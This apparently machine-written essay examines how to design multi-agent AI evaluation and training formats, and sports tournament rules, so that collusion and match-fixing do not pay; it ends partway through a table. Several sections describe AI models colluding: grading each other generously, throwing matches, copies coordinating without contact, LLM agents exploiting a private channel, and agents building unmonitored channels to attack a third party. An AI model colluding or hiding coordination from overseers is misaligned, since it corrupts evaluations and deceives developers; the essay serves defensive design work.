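# Designing multi-agent AI training and evaluation so that collusion does not pay

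## What does it mean for collusion never to be a best response?

Developers often train and test AI models by having them interact with one another, because fixed lists of questions run out and for some tasks no person can check the answers. These models, called entrants, may play matches, argue, or mark one another's work. A set of rules, called the format, determines who meets whom, what each entrant knows, how results turn into scores and what reward each score earns. Collusion is joint behaviour by some of the entrants that raises their combined payoff and defeats the purpose of the format. Two models collude if they agree to give each other top marks or to take turns losing. Organisers of sports tournaments face the same problem, and since about 2009 computer scientists have studied mathematically which tournament rules can resist it.

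Four common formats in AI development depend on real competition. In a league, many models play one another, and the results determine how they rank or which of them go on to further training. The ranking measures strength only if every model tries to win. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who relies on each debater to expose the other's errors and has no reason to doubt them if they leave those errors unchallenged. In self-play, copies of one model take different sides of a game, so the opposition gets harder as the model improves, unless the copies go easy on each other. In mutual grading, models mark one another's answers to questions that may have no answer key, and a high mark is evidence of quality only if the graders did not agree on it in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact,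 says that several promising approaches to AI safety rely on a lack of cooperation between systems and may fail if the systems learn to collude unnoticed.

### Why checking one participant at a time is not enough

A payoff is the number that a participant is trying to maximize, such as points, prize money, or the reward signal in training. A best response is the strategy that gives a participant the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every participant is playing a best response to the others, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone.

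Suppose two models, A and B, grade each other's mediocre essays. Each model can grade honestly or inflate the mark. A model earns 3 points if its essay gets a high mark, and 1 point if the mark it gives matches a hidden reference grade. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B grades honestly | B inflates |
|---|---|---|
| **A grades honestly** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **A inflates** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

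If B is honest, A gets 1 for honesty and 0 for inflating. If B inflates, A gets 4 for honesty and 3 for inflating. Honesty is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B, so mutual honesty is the only Nash equilibrium. That doesn't make the format safe, because this is a prisoner's dilemma: two models that both inflate get 3 points each instead of 1, and the developer gets two worthless grades. The pair's joint gain, meaning the rise in its total payoff when the models arrange results instead of competing, is 4 points. This gain is possible because the total payoff varies between outcomes. In a constant-sum game, where the total is always the same, the two players couldn't increase it by colluding.

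The test failed because a best response is calculated with everyone else's strategy held fixed, while colluders change their strategies together. Game theorists call this a joint deviation. In 1959, the economist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of any size can deviate jointly so that all its members gain while everyone outside the group keeps the same strategy. Mutual honesty in the grading game is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one.

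### Three levels of protection

Work on tournaments has defined these conditions precisely for a single prize. In the standard model, every entrant plays every other once, and a rule picks the winner from the full table of results, possibly by lottery. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024), in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, distinguish three things a designer might want from such a rule.

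The most basic requirement is that no entrant, acting alone, can raise its own chance of the prize by losing a winnable match. A rule that meets this requirement is called monotone, and some real formats are not. At the 2012 Olympics, officials disqualified four women's badminton pairs for trying to lose group matches to get an easier draw in the knockout stage.

A more demanding requirement is that no coalition can make all its members better off by fixing the matches between them. Pennock and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, called Pareto non-manipulability, which also forbids deals in which one partner gains and the other loses nothing. Such a deal is possible in a knockout with a random draw if a strong entrant beats everyone except one weak opponent, which loses to everyone else. The weak entrant cannot win the event, so it loses nothing by throwing its match against the strong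 entrant, which is then certain to win.

The most demanding requirement is that no coalition can raise its total payoff, even through a deal in which some members lose but others gain more. In the standard example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose the rule gives each entrant a 1/3 chance of winning the prize. If C loses to A on purpose, A is undefeated and is certain to win under any rule that always picks an undefeated entrant. A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1 and C's falls from 1/3 to 0, so the pair's total rises from 2/3 to 1. A rule that allows this deal can still be Pareto non-manipulable, because C loses by it. No rule that always picks an undefeated entrant can prevent all such gains, so *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) and later work measure a rule by the largest joint gain it allows.

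A rule that stops a group from raising its members' total also stops deals that benefit every member, since any such deal raises the total. But the rule may not be monotone. Throwing a match could raise the loser's chance by exactly as much as it lowers the winner's, which rewards losing without changing the pair's total, so a designer has to check separately for manipulation by a single agent.

Pennock and colleagues use a single number, the selfishness parameter λ, to describe the range between caring only about oneself and caring only about the total. It is the number of units of joint gain that a participant demands for each unit of its own chance that it gives up. In the circle, C gives up 1/3 and the joint gain is also 1/3, so C agrees to the deal if its λ is below 1 and refuses otherwise. *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang,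 2026) describes λ = 0 as complete selflessness and an infinite λ as complete selfishness. When λ is 0, a rule must prevent every pair from raising its total chance, whereas when λ is infinite, it only has to rule out deals in which one partner gains and the other loses nothing.

λ describes the participants and is not a grade for the rule. A rule that is safe for pairs with λ = 2 may not help a designer whose entrants would willingly sacrifice themselves for each other.

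### Which participants need which protection

Collusion is easiest to prevent among strangers who cannot compensate each other. C has no reason to give up its chance for A's benefit, so the designer need only worry about deals that leave no member worse off. Some of those deals will still fail because the members don't trust each other. In the grading game, a model that breaks the pact gets 4 points instead of 3 while its partner gets nothing, so strangers who meet once and cannot make binding commitments may well expect to be cheated. Game theorists have a weaker condition for this situation, coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts only deviations that the members would themselves stick to. Relying on it is risky in AI training, where the same entrants often meet thousands of times.

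If partners can pay each other, the design must ensure that collusion cannot raise their combined payoff. Suppose the prize in the circle is worth 300. If C loses to A on purpose, C gives up an expected 100 and A gains an expected 200. The deal hurts C without a bribe, but any bribe between 100 and 200 leaves both of them better off. Instead of money, AI models could offer a generous grade in the next round or throw a match in return.

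Pennock and colleagues point out that such arrangements are rarer in sport than the theory predicts, and they attribute this to friction. The briber may not pay, officials may punish the pair, and throwing a match does some damage to a player's reputation. These are good reasons to think that λ is well above zero for human athletes, but it is less clear that they apply to software.

For copies of one model, or several entries from one developer, they plausibly do not carry over at all. A developer with two entries in a league wants one of them to win and may not mind which, so neither entry has to pay or trust the other. If the entries act as the developer would wish, λ is zero.

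Copies can both choose to inflate even when they don't serve a common owner's interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an argument that decision theorists have made about the prisoner's dilemma. A player who faces a sufficiently similar opponent can expect the opponent to choose as it does, so either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate. In the grading game, this leaves only the payoffs 1, 1 and 3, 3, so both copies inflate without exchanging a message. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, but a designer only needs to know whether models act on it.

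Throwing a match differs in that one copy gains and the other loses. But suppose the draw assigns places at random, and both copies follow the same policy of losing to the other whenever that would leave the other undefeated. Each copy is then as likely to be given a win as to give one away, so before the draw each can expect half of the pair's total. Even a wholly selfish copy therefore does best under the policy that maximizes that total.

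Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group of systems as a collective agent when describing its joint actions as the rational pursuit of some goal successfully predicts what the group does. They apply this criterion to actor-critic learning, a common design in which one component, the critic, tries to predict rewards accurately and another, the actor, picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither component maximises the true reward, but the whole system behaves as if it did. A group can therefore pursue a goal that none of its members has, and a designer who inspects each member's payoffs separately can miss that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues add that notions of rationality other than best response may be relevant where agents interact with copies of themselves.

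A tournament designer can apply this idea by treating the coalition as a single participant, whose payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, and asking whether honest competition is that participant's best response to whatever the outsiders do. If it is for every coalition that could form, collusion is never a best response for a coalition as a whole. This is the same condition on totals as before, and it seems prudent to require it for copies or stablemates until somebody has measured a λ above zero.

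### What counts as collusion

In everyday use, collusion involves a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders that harms someone else. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the last of these. It drops secrecy because the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide what they do, and it drops intention to avoid assuming that an artificial system has intentions.

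Their definition compares a baseline joint policy π, a complete description of how everyone behaves, with an alternative π′. There must be at least two colluders and at least one victim, and no one can be both. The alternative is *weakly collusive* if every colluder's expected payoff is higher under π′ than under π and every victim's is lower. It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria. Strong collusion is stable because no colluder gains by dropping out. A format in which colluding is never a best response for any individual excludes strong collusion but not weak collusion, as the grading game showed.

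Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, applied the weak definition to language models playing Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game in which only the next player may challenge a claim. They gave two of the players a private channel. The pair's challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307, and its mean score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80. The other two players' mean score fell from 3.89 without the channel to 3.06 with it. Both inequalities in the definition hold, so this is weak collusion, though the victims lost much less than the colluders gained and the definition ignores the size of these changes. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test for strong collusion, because language models need not play equilibria and checking would have required a separate analysis.

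In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) say they think the definition is unsuitable for language models. It assumes that each agent has a known utility, and they doubt that such models have coherent ones. It also counts only harm to the players. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents built unmonitored communication channels and used them to coordinate attacks on a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. No agent was worse off, so the definition would miss this case. A definition that required secrecy might have missed it too, because investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. Rose and colleagues instead count an action as harmful if the platform's operator judges it so, and they require that the colluders have communicated, even if only by observing one another's past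 actions.

The point about victims is a good one, because neither model in the grading game loses from the pact, so Foxabbott and colleagues' definition applies only if the developer counts as a player with a payoff. The worry about utilities matters less in a designed format, where the designer sets the scores and can at least calculate which arrangements they reward. Requiring communication seems wrong for copies of the same model, which may inflate each other's grades without any contact.

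A more basic objection is that collusion is just cooperation that somebody dislikes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* comes close to this view by defining AI collusion as unwanted cooperation. Innocent cooperation can also benefit those involved at someone else's expense. If a monitoring model reports a misbehaving agent to a human auditor and together they shut the agent down, they have cooperated at its expense, but few people would call that collusion. One reply is to make secrecy part of the definition after all, as *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) does in defining collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules. But this would exclude two models that openly agreed to give each other full marks, even though their pact would ruin a grading scheme as much as a secret one would.

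A better reply is that a format, unlike society at large, can have a purpose that its designer states before anyone plays. A league is meant to find the strongest entrant, a debate to lead the judge to the right answer, and a grading scheme to produce accurate grades. Cooperation is collusion if it raises the partners' payoff while defeating that purpose, and teamwork if it serves the purpose, even when a loser resents it. Other researchers use similar standards. *Colosseum* (2026) audits teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate by measuring how far they fall short of the joint objective set for them. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents.

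Whether behavior counts as collusion still depends on what the designer wanted, and if that purpose is vague, it will be unclear what counts. For example, two models from one team may share their analysis of an opponent in a league meant to rank development teams, but the same exchange would spoil the results of a league meant to rank individual models. The designer therefore has to state the league's purpose before the first match.

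## Can any rule for choosing a winner make match-fixing unprofitable?

Most research on this question uses the standard model, in which each of n entrants plays every other once for a single prize. No match ends in a draw, and a rule uses the results to determine each entrant's probability of winning the prize. The organiser can hold a lottery with these probabilities or, if the prize is money, divide it in proportion to them. Everyone knows beforehand who would beat whom, although the guarantees below also hold when results depend partly on luck. A coalition can change only the results of matches between its own members, by having one lose to another on purpose.

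The model needs a minimum standard of fairness, because an organiser could make match-fixing useless by ignoring the results and picking the winner at random. The usual standard is the undefeated-winner condition, or Condorcet consistency, under which an entrant that beats all the others must win the prize with certainty. This condition is weak because it does not restrict the rule when every entrant has lost at least once.

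### Three entrants in a circle

In the same circle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, any of the three pairs, not only A and C, can make one entrant undefeated by reversing the result of their match.

*Nonmanipulable Selections from a Tournament* (Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2009) uses this circle to show that no rule without a lottery is safe. If the rule picks C, A and B have nothing to lose, so A can throw its match to B. B is then undefeated, and the undefeated-winner condition forces the rule to pick B. The same argument works if the rule picks A or B, with the letters rotated.

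A lottery reduces the problem but cannot remove it, as Altman and Kleinberg showed in *Nonmanipulable Randomized Tournament Selections* (2010). Jon Schneider, Ariel Schvartzman and Matthew Weinberg then worked out how much must remain, in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*. Call the three probabilities a, b and c. They add up to 1, and each of them belongs to two of the three pairs, so

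(a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a) = 2.

The three pairs' combined chances add up to 2, so at least one pair starts with a combined chance of 2/3 or less. That pair can raise its combined chance to 1 by fixing its match, a joint gain of at least 1/3. Equal chances keep the largest such gain as small as possible. If A, B and C have chances of 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5, for example, B and C start with 1/2 between them and can gain the other 1/2. Adding entrants that lose to all three doesn't help, since they can only take probability away from those three.

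The circle also gives limits for two other ways of measuring a fix. One is the pair's chance of winning after the fix divided by its chance before. Some pair goes from 2/3 or less to 1, so this ratio is at least 3/2.

The other is the selfishness parameter λ, the joint gain that an entrant demands per unit of its own chance. If C throws its match to A, C gives up c. The pair had a + c and now has 1, so its joint gain is b, the whole of the third entrant's chance. C refuses only if b is no more than λc. The other two fixes require c to be no more than λa, and a to be no more than λb. Adding the three conditions gives

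a + b + c ≤ λ(a + b + c),

which is impossible if λ is below 1. Pennock and colleagues published this bound in 2024.

For two entries from one developer, whose λ may be zero, every rule that picks an undefeated entrant whenever there is one therefore leaves some table of results in which cheating is worth at least a third of the prize. That is a worst case, and if an outsider is undefeated, for instance, the pair can't gain by cheating. But Schneider and colleagues note that the circle does occur at the highest levels of professional sport.

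### Rules that get down to one third

The most familiar rule, used in many leagues, gives the title to the entrant with the most wins, and it does far worse. Suppose there are 101 entrants in a ring, each of which beats the 50 after it and loses to the 50 before it. All of them finish on 50 wins, so however the organiser breaks the tie, some entrant and the one after it have a combined chance of winning of at most 2/101. If the first deliberately loses to the second, the second finishes alone on 51 wins and takes the title. The pair's combined chance rises by at least 99/101, and this gain approaches 1 as the league grows.

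A knockout with a random draw does much better. In this rule, called Randomized Single Elimination Bracket, the organiser places the entrants at random in a bracket, with byes if their number is not a power of two. The loser of each match is eliminated, and the last entrant left wins. Suppose the four entrants are Strong, Weak, P and Q. Strong beats P and Q but loses to Weak, Weak loses to P and Q, and P beats Q. There are three equally likely draws.

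| First-round matches | Winner if everyone is honest | Winner if Weak throws its match to Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong–Weak, P–Q | P | Strong |
| Strong–P, Weak–Q | Strong | Strong |
| Strong–Q, Weak–P | Strong | Strong |

The fix changes the winner in one draw out of three, so the pair's chance rises from 2/3 to 1. Schneider and colleagues proved that no pair can gain more than this 1/3, whatever the number of entrants. A fix can help only in a bracket where the two partners meet and the one that ought to win would lose to some later opponent, K. If K's part of that bracket is swapped with either partner's part, the partners either never meet or have no reason to cheat if they do. With some further swaps, each bracket that rewards cheating can be matched with two that don't, and no harmless bracket is used twice.

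This guarantee lasts only until the organiser publishes the draw. Strong and Weak then know whether they will meet, and if they will meet, the fix is worth the whole prize to them instead of a third of it. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest releasing the bracket as late as possible. They also think heavy punishments may be necessary even in the best format, because a third of the value of an Olympic gold medal is still a great deal.

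Randomized Death Match has the same limit of 1/3. The organiser picks two of the remaining entrants at random, looks up who won their match, eliminates the loser, and repeats until one entrant is left. In the four-entrant example, Strong wins with probability 1/2 and Weak with probability 1/6, so the pair again has a combined 2/3 chance of winning and can gain 1/3. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a third rule with this limit, Randomized King of the Hill. It picks a random entrant, eliminates it together with everyone it beat, and repeats until one of those remaining has beaten all the rest. All three rules are monotone, so no entrant can help itself by losing.

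The limit of 1/3 alone does not distinguish the knockout from the Death Match. A pair with a tiny chance of winning could multiply that chance many times over without exceeding the limit. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, give an example with four entrants, here called W, X, Y and Z. W beats only X, X beats only Y, Y beats W and Z, and Z beats W and X.

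In a knockout, neither W nor X can win without match-fixing. W must meet Y or Z, and it loses to both. X can beat Y in the first round, but then it loses to Z in the final. If W throws its match to X, then in the one draw out of three that pairs them, X reaches the final and beats Y. The pair's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1/3. No finite multiple of 0 is 1/3, so the knockout fails the ratio test whatever finite ratio is permitted.

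Under Randomized Death Match, the same pair starts with a 2/9 chance of winning and can raise it to 1/3, a ratio of 3/2. Ding and colleagues proved in 2026 that the ratio never exceeds 3/2 under this rule, so it is also the best possible by this measure. They argue by induction on the number of entrants, comparing what can happen after each possible first elimination. The only difficult case is a thrower that has lost exactly one match. If the entrant that beat it is eliminated first, the thrower has beaten everyone who remains, so the pair was certain to win even without cheating. This offsets the cases in which cheating helps.

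If no fix can multiply a pair's chance of winning by more than δ, none can add more than 1 − 1/δ to that chance, which is 1/3 when δ is 3/2. An organiser who worries only about fixes by pairs, and doesn't know how selfish the pairs are, has good reason to prefer Randomized Death Match to the knockout. However, Randomized Death Match requires every entrant to play every other, which takes 2,016 matches with 64 entrants, while a knockout takes 63.

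### Larger coalitions

Bigger coalitions can gain more from match-fixing. The circle can be extended to 2k − 1 entrants, each of which beats the next k − 1. Any entrant and the k − 1 that beat it can form a coalition of k and fix their matches to make that entrant undefeated. Without fixing, these coalitions have an average chance of k/(2k − 1) of including the winner, so at least one of them can raise its chance by (k − 1)/(2k − 1) or more. This minimum is 2/5 for a coalition of three and approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow.

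| Coalition size | Every rule allows a gain of at least | The best known rule allows at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Any size | slightly more than 1/2 | 2/3 |

Schneider and colleagues conjectured that (k − 1)/(2k − 1) was the true limit for every k. Schvartzman and colleagues refuted this by showing that with 1,878 entrants, no rule that meets the undefeated-winner condition can limit every coalition of up to 939 entrants to a gain of 1/2. Their own computer searches, which covered only up to seven entrants, had found many rules that seemed to respect the conjectured limit.

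Schvartzman and colleagues identified one rule that would have to work if any rule did. It is based on a game in which two players each name an entrant at the same moment, and the player whose entrant beats the other's wins. This game has exactly one best way of choosing at random, and the rule awards the prize with those same probabilities. They then found a table of results for six entrants in which three partners could raise their combined chance under this rule from 4/9 to 1, a gain of 5/9. Replacing each of the six entrants with a group of 313 extends the failure to every rule.

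Coalitions of three are a more practical concern than conspiracies of 939 athletes, and the best possible limit on their gains is still unknown. Atanas Dinev and Matthew Weinberg showed that under Randomized Death Match, three partners can raise their combined chance of winning by at most 31/60. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup, 2024) lowers this limit to 1/2 while keeping monotonicity and the limit of 1/3 for pairs. Its rule favours entrants with only one or two losses, along with the entrants that beat them, because these entrants can produce an undefeated winner by cheating. If every entrant has lost at least three matches, the rule picks a winner at random from the whole field. An entrant that lost all its matches then has the same chance as the league leader, which the undefeated-winner condition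 permits.

Schvartzman and colleagues also devised the only known rule that limits the gain for coalitions of every size to 2/3. When nobody is undefeated, the rule uses the probabilities from the naming game two times in three, and otherwise draws a name from the whole field. Those probabilities give at least 1/2 to any coalition that could create an undefeated entrant, so such a coalition starts with at least a 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 chance of winning and can gain no more than 2/3. A fix that creates no undefeated entrant matters only when the rule uses the naming game's probabilities, which happens two times in three, so it cannot gain more than 2/3 either.

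However, this rule is not monotone, which means that in some tables an entrant can improve its own chance of winning by losing a match on purpose, without a partner. That would be a bad trade for most organisers, because losing a match is much easier than arranging a large conspiracy.

### How much must an entrant have to lose?

These limits all assume partners who care only about their combined chance of winning. If entrants care more about themselves, many fixed matches stop being worthwhile, provided that the entrant asked to lose has a decent chance of winning overall. If entrants are wholly selfish, a rule can remove the problem. One that Altman and Kleinberg studied picks the winner at random from the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Under this rule, no coalition of any size can fix matches to help one of its members without hurting another.

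Between the extremes, the rules known before 2025 did badly, always because of some version of the Strong and Weak example. Under Randomized Death Match with n entrants, Weak's own chance of winning is only 2/(n(n − 1)), and the joint gain from throwing its match to Strong is n − 2 times as large. With 100 entrants, Weak refuses only if its λ is at least 98. This is little protection, since even a rule that draws a name from the whole field whenever nobody is undefeated requires the same λ. The knockout fails for every λ, because Weak has no chance of winning and so gives up nothing by throwing the match.

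In 2024, Pennock and colleagues used a computer to find rules that work at λ = 1, the theoretical minimum, for up to six entrants. They conjectured that such rules exist for any number of entrants. The search could not go much further because the number of possible tables of results grows from 32,768 with six entrants to about 35 trillion with ten.

Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang found the first rule that works at a fixed λ for any number of entrants. They began with a simpler rule based only on the number of wins. Each extra win doubles an entrant's score, and the entrant's chance of the prize is proportional to that score. This simpler rule limits pairs to a ratio of 7/2, but it fails badly once λ is introduced.

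Suppose there are ten entrants. Strong beats everyone except Weak, Weak loses to everyone except Strong, and the other eight beat one another in order of strength. Strong has eight wins and a 1/3 chance of the prize. Weak has one win and a 1/384 chance. If Weak throws its match against Strong, it gives up its own chance but makes Strong certain to win, which raises their combined chance by 255/384. Weak would need a λ of 255 to refuse. The gain is this large because a win over the best entrant counts for no more than a win over the worst, even though Weak's win is the only result that keeps Strong from being certain of the prize.

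Their improved rule also rewards an entrant for the quality of the opponents it beats. An entrant's probability of winning is twice its own score plus the scores of everyone it beat, divided by 14. Any leftover probability is split equally among all entrants. An entrant with a single loss has a score of 1, so its probability of winning is at least 2/14, and that of the opponent who beat it is at least 1/14. If that opponent throws the match instead, the entrant gains at most 12/14. This is at most twelve times what the thrower loses, so the pair's joint gain is at most eleven times the thrower's loss, and the rule works at λ = 11.

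In September 2026, Ding and colleagues reduced this to 2 by making each win triple the score and adding a bonus for "blockers", the entrants that beat someone with only one loss. Nobody has yet closed the gap between 2 and the theoretical minimum of 1.

The bonus can place a weak entrant ahead of a much stronger one. In the example with ten entrants, the new rule gives Strong about 44% of the prize and Weak, with a single win, about 21%. The second-strongest entrant gets only 18%, even though it won eight of its nine matches, as Strong did. The rule gives Weak a larger share because Weak will turn down a bribe only if it has something to lose. But this result would look strange in a contest meant to reward the best performers.

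Despite its low λ, Ding and colleagues' rule is a poor choice when colluding partners don't mind which of them wins. The paper describes a family of tables in which the leader loses only to one entrant, the blocker, which wins little more than half of its matches. As the number of entrants grows, the rule gives the leader about a 13% chance of winning the tournament and the blocker about 29%. If the blocker throws its match against the leader, the pair's combined chance rises from 42% to 100%, a gain of 58 percentage points. Randomized Death Match never allows a pair to gain more than 33. It would therefore be better for containing collusion between two entries from the same developer, while Ding and colleagues' rule would be better for rivals who each want to win themselves.

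### Paying for every win

The remaining option is to give up the undefeated-winner condition. Altman and colleagues replaced it with a much weaker one, which requires only that every entrant win under some table of results. For three entrants, even this condition is incompatible with stopping pairs from gaining by fixing their match. For any other number, they found a monotone rule that meets the condition, uses no lottery and stops pairs from gaining this way.

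One rule for four entrants, A, B, C and D, uses only the results of A's matches against B and C. If A wins both, A gets the prize. If A loses to only one of them, that opponent gets it. If A loses to both, D gets it. No pair can profit by fixing the match between them, but no organiser would use this rule, because D can win the prize without winning a match, or win every match and get nothing.

Win-share scoring is more sensible. Altman and Kleinberg describe it as a lottery in which the organiser draws two entrants at random and gives the prize to whichever won their match. With n entrants there are n(n − 1)/2 matches, so this is the same as splitting the prize into that many equal parts and paying one part for each win.

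A match between two partners always gives the pair one win, so fixing it only moves that win from one partner to the other. The same is true of every match inside a coalition of any size, so the joint gain from fixing is exactly zero, even for partners who are completely selfless. Losing to an outsider takes a win away from the coalition. The rule is also strictly monotone, because every loss lowers the loser's own share.

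The cost falls on the best entrant. If it wins all n − 1 of its matches, its share is

(n − 1) × 2/(n(n − 1)) = 2/n.

Altman and Kleinberg proved that if a rule must leave coalitions of three with nothing to gain, it can give an entrant who beats all the others at most a 2/n chance of winning, where n is the number of entrants. That is 20% with ten entrants and 2% with a hundred. Suppose the entrants form a clear order in which everyone beats all those below, and take three neighbours in this order. If the highest loses to the lowest on purpose, the three beat each other in a circle, and a rule that ignores names must give them equal chances. The thrown match cannot change the total chance of the pair or of the trio, so the middle entrant's chance stays the same and must have been exactly halfway between the other two. This holds all the way up the order, so the chances rise in equal steps.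 Their average is at most 1/n and the lowest is at least zero, so the highest is at most 2/n.

If the organiser only needs to deter match-fixing by pairs, the rule can give an undefeated entrant a better chance of winning. That chance still cannot exceed 2/3, because any pair in the circle could secure it by fixing their match, so every pair would have to start with at least that much between them. For six entrants, Altman and Kleinberg computed a rule that gives an undefeated entrant a 1/2 chance, compared with 1/3 under win-share scoring. The rule is monotone, always awards the prize, and never gives it to an entrant without a win.

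An organiser can also mix the two approaches. With ten entrants, tossing a fair coin to choose between Randomized Death Match and win-share scoring gives an undefeated entrant 60% of the prize on average and limits a pair's joint gain from match-fixing to 1/6 of the prize. Weighting the coin towards Randomized Death Match raises both the undefeated entrant's expected share and the most a pair can gain by cheating.

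The organiser can avoid this trade-off by paying for wins and separately naming the entrant with the most wins as champion, but only if the title is worth nothing. If the title brings fame or a place in the next round, it is a second prize awarded under the most-wins rule, and a pair that fixes a match can gain almost all of its value.

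## Why do several qualifying places invite arranged results?

Large tournaments usually divide the entrants into groups, have each entrant play all the others in its group, and send the best two or three through to a knockout. Fixing a match then requires much less sacrifice. An entrant that throws a match when only one place is available gives up whatever chance it had of winning that place, but when two are available, a single result can put both opponents through and eliminate a third team that isn't playing. Neither opponent needs a bribe, so even entrants that care only about themselves have a reason to agree.

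Suppose four football teams have 4, 4, 1 and 1 points after two of their three matches, and the two leaders meet in the last round. A win earns three points and a draw one. If the leaders draw, both finish on 5 points, and neither of the other teams can get more than 4. If one leader loses, it stays on 4 and another team may overtake it on goal difference. The group's total payoff is constant because it always awards two qualifying places, but the leaders' share can vary, and a draw guarantees them both places.

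### West Germany v Austria, 1982

The best-known case is from the 1982 World Cup, when a win earned two points. Algeria played its last group match the day before West Germany met Austria, so both teams knew what result they needed.

| Before the last match | Played | Points | Goals | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | 3–0 | +3 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 5–5 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | 5–3 | +2 |
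| Chile | 3 | 0 | 3–8 | −5 |

A West German win by one or two goals would put both teams through, because West Germany would reach 4 points and Austria would keep a better goal difference than Algeria. A draw would eliminate West Germany, and a 3–0 defeat would eliminate Austria. West Germany scored within ten minutes. The mathematician Julien Guyon recounts in *Using mathematics for a fairer FIFA World Cup* (Ingenius, 2023) that the teams then stopped attacking each other for the remaining 80 minutes. Algeria complained to FIFA without success.

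FIFA has since required the last two matches in each group to start at the same time, so opponents no longer know the other result in advance. This doesn't help when a draw is enough for both teams whatever happens in the other match. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments*, examined all 15 situations that can arise after two rounds when two teams qualify and goal difference breaks ties. Only one has a result that guarantees places to two opponents who both still need them. In that situation, the teams have 4, 4, 1 and 1 points, and the two leaders play each other and need only a draw. In simulations of the World Cups from 2010 to 2022, such matches made up 1.13% of last-round matches, or about one every five or six tournaments. Germany and the United States played one in 2014.

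That definition is strict, and teams can settle for a result without meeting it. When Denmark played France in 2018, France had already qualified and needed only a draw to finish first, and Denmark needed only a draw to qualify. It was the tournament's only goalless match, and Denmark's coach said afterwards that his team "would have been stupid to open up a lot of space". Guyon (2020), in *Risk of Collusion*, counts this as tacit collusion, in which two teams act on a shared interest without discussing it. He also describes a 2017 qualifying match that Peru and Colombia drew 1–1, a result that suited both. According to a newspaper report he cites, Colombia's captain admitted that he had discussed playing for a draw with his opponents.

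### When losing is better than winning

Group stages can also reward a team for losing on purpose, even when it isn't colluding with another team. In the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics, the top two pairs from each of four groups advanced to a knockout stage, and the organisers had set the bracket in advance. One of the favourites unexpectedly finished second in Group D. Two pairs in Group A had each won both of their matches and had already qualified when they met in the last round of the group stage.

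| Result for a Group A pair | Place in group | Earliest possible meeting with the favourites from Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Win | First | Semi-final |
| Loss | Second | Final |

Both pairs therefore wanted to lose. Officials disqualified four pairs, from this match and another, for "not using one's best efforts to win a match". But the two Group A pairs were not colluding. Their interests were still opposed, because only one of them could get the easier draw by losing.

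Pauly (2014), in *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, modelled competitions in which the top two entrants of each round-robin group advance. He proved that, under reasonable side conditions, no such format is strategy-proof, meaning that a team can sometimes improve its chances of winning the competition by losing a match on purpose.

Even if the knockout pairings are drawn at random after the group stage, so that first and second place are worth the same, a team that is sure to qualify can influence who qualifies with it. Suppose Strong has 6 points after two rounds, Weak has 2, and Middle and Fourth have 1 each. In the last round, Strong plays Weak and Middle plays Fourth. If Strong wins, Middle can take second place by beating Fourth. If Strong loses, Weak finishes on 5 points and neither Middle nor Fourth can catch it. Strong finishes first either way, so it has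 a reason to lose if it would rather face Weak than Middle later on.

Vong (2017), cited by Csató and Gyimesi, showed more generally that tournaments with several stages can always give rise to such manipulation if more than one team qualifies from a group. Letting only the group winner through would remove the opportunity, but then many teams would have nothing left to play for by the last round. Losing can also benefit a player when no knockout stage follows. *Strategic Manipulations in Round-Robin Tournaments* (Krumer, Megidish and Sela, 2020) analyses groups of four equally strong players with two identical prizes, where effort lowers a player's payoff whether or not the player wins. After some first-round results, a player can increase its expected payoff by losing in the second round.

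In *Choose your opponent* (2022), Guyon proposes letting the teams with the best group results pick their opponents in the knockout. The trouble in 2012 arose because a group winner was stuck with a harder opponent than the runner-up, and this format would prevent that. Guyon says that the format "essentially" solves the problem. It doesn't solve it completely, because Strong would still have a reason to help Weak through so that it could choose to play Weak.

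### Places awarded by more than one tournament

The same incentive appears when teams can qualify through several competitions. Dagaev and Sonin (2013), in *Winning by Losing*, give an example in which four teams, A, B, C and D, play two round-robin tournaments. The winner of each qualifies for an international competition. If one team wins both, the vacant place goes to the runner-up of the first tournament. A has won the first tournament and B came second. B's last match in the second tournament is against A.

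| B's result against A | Winner of the second tournament | Teams that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A | A and B |
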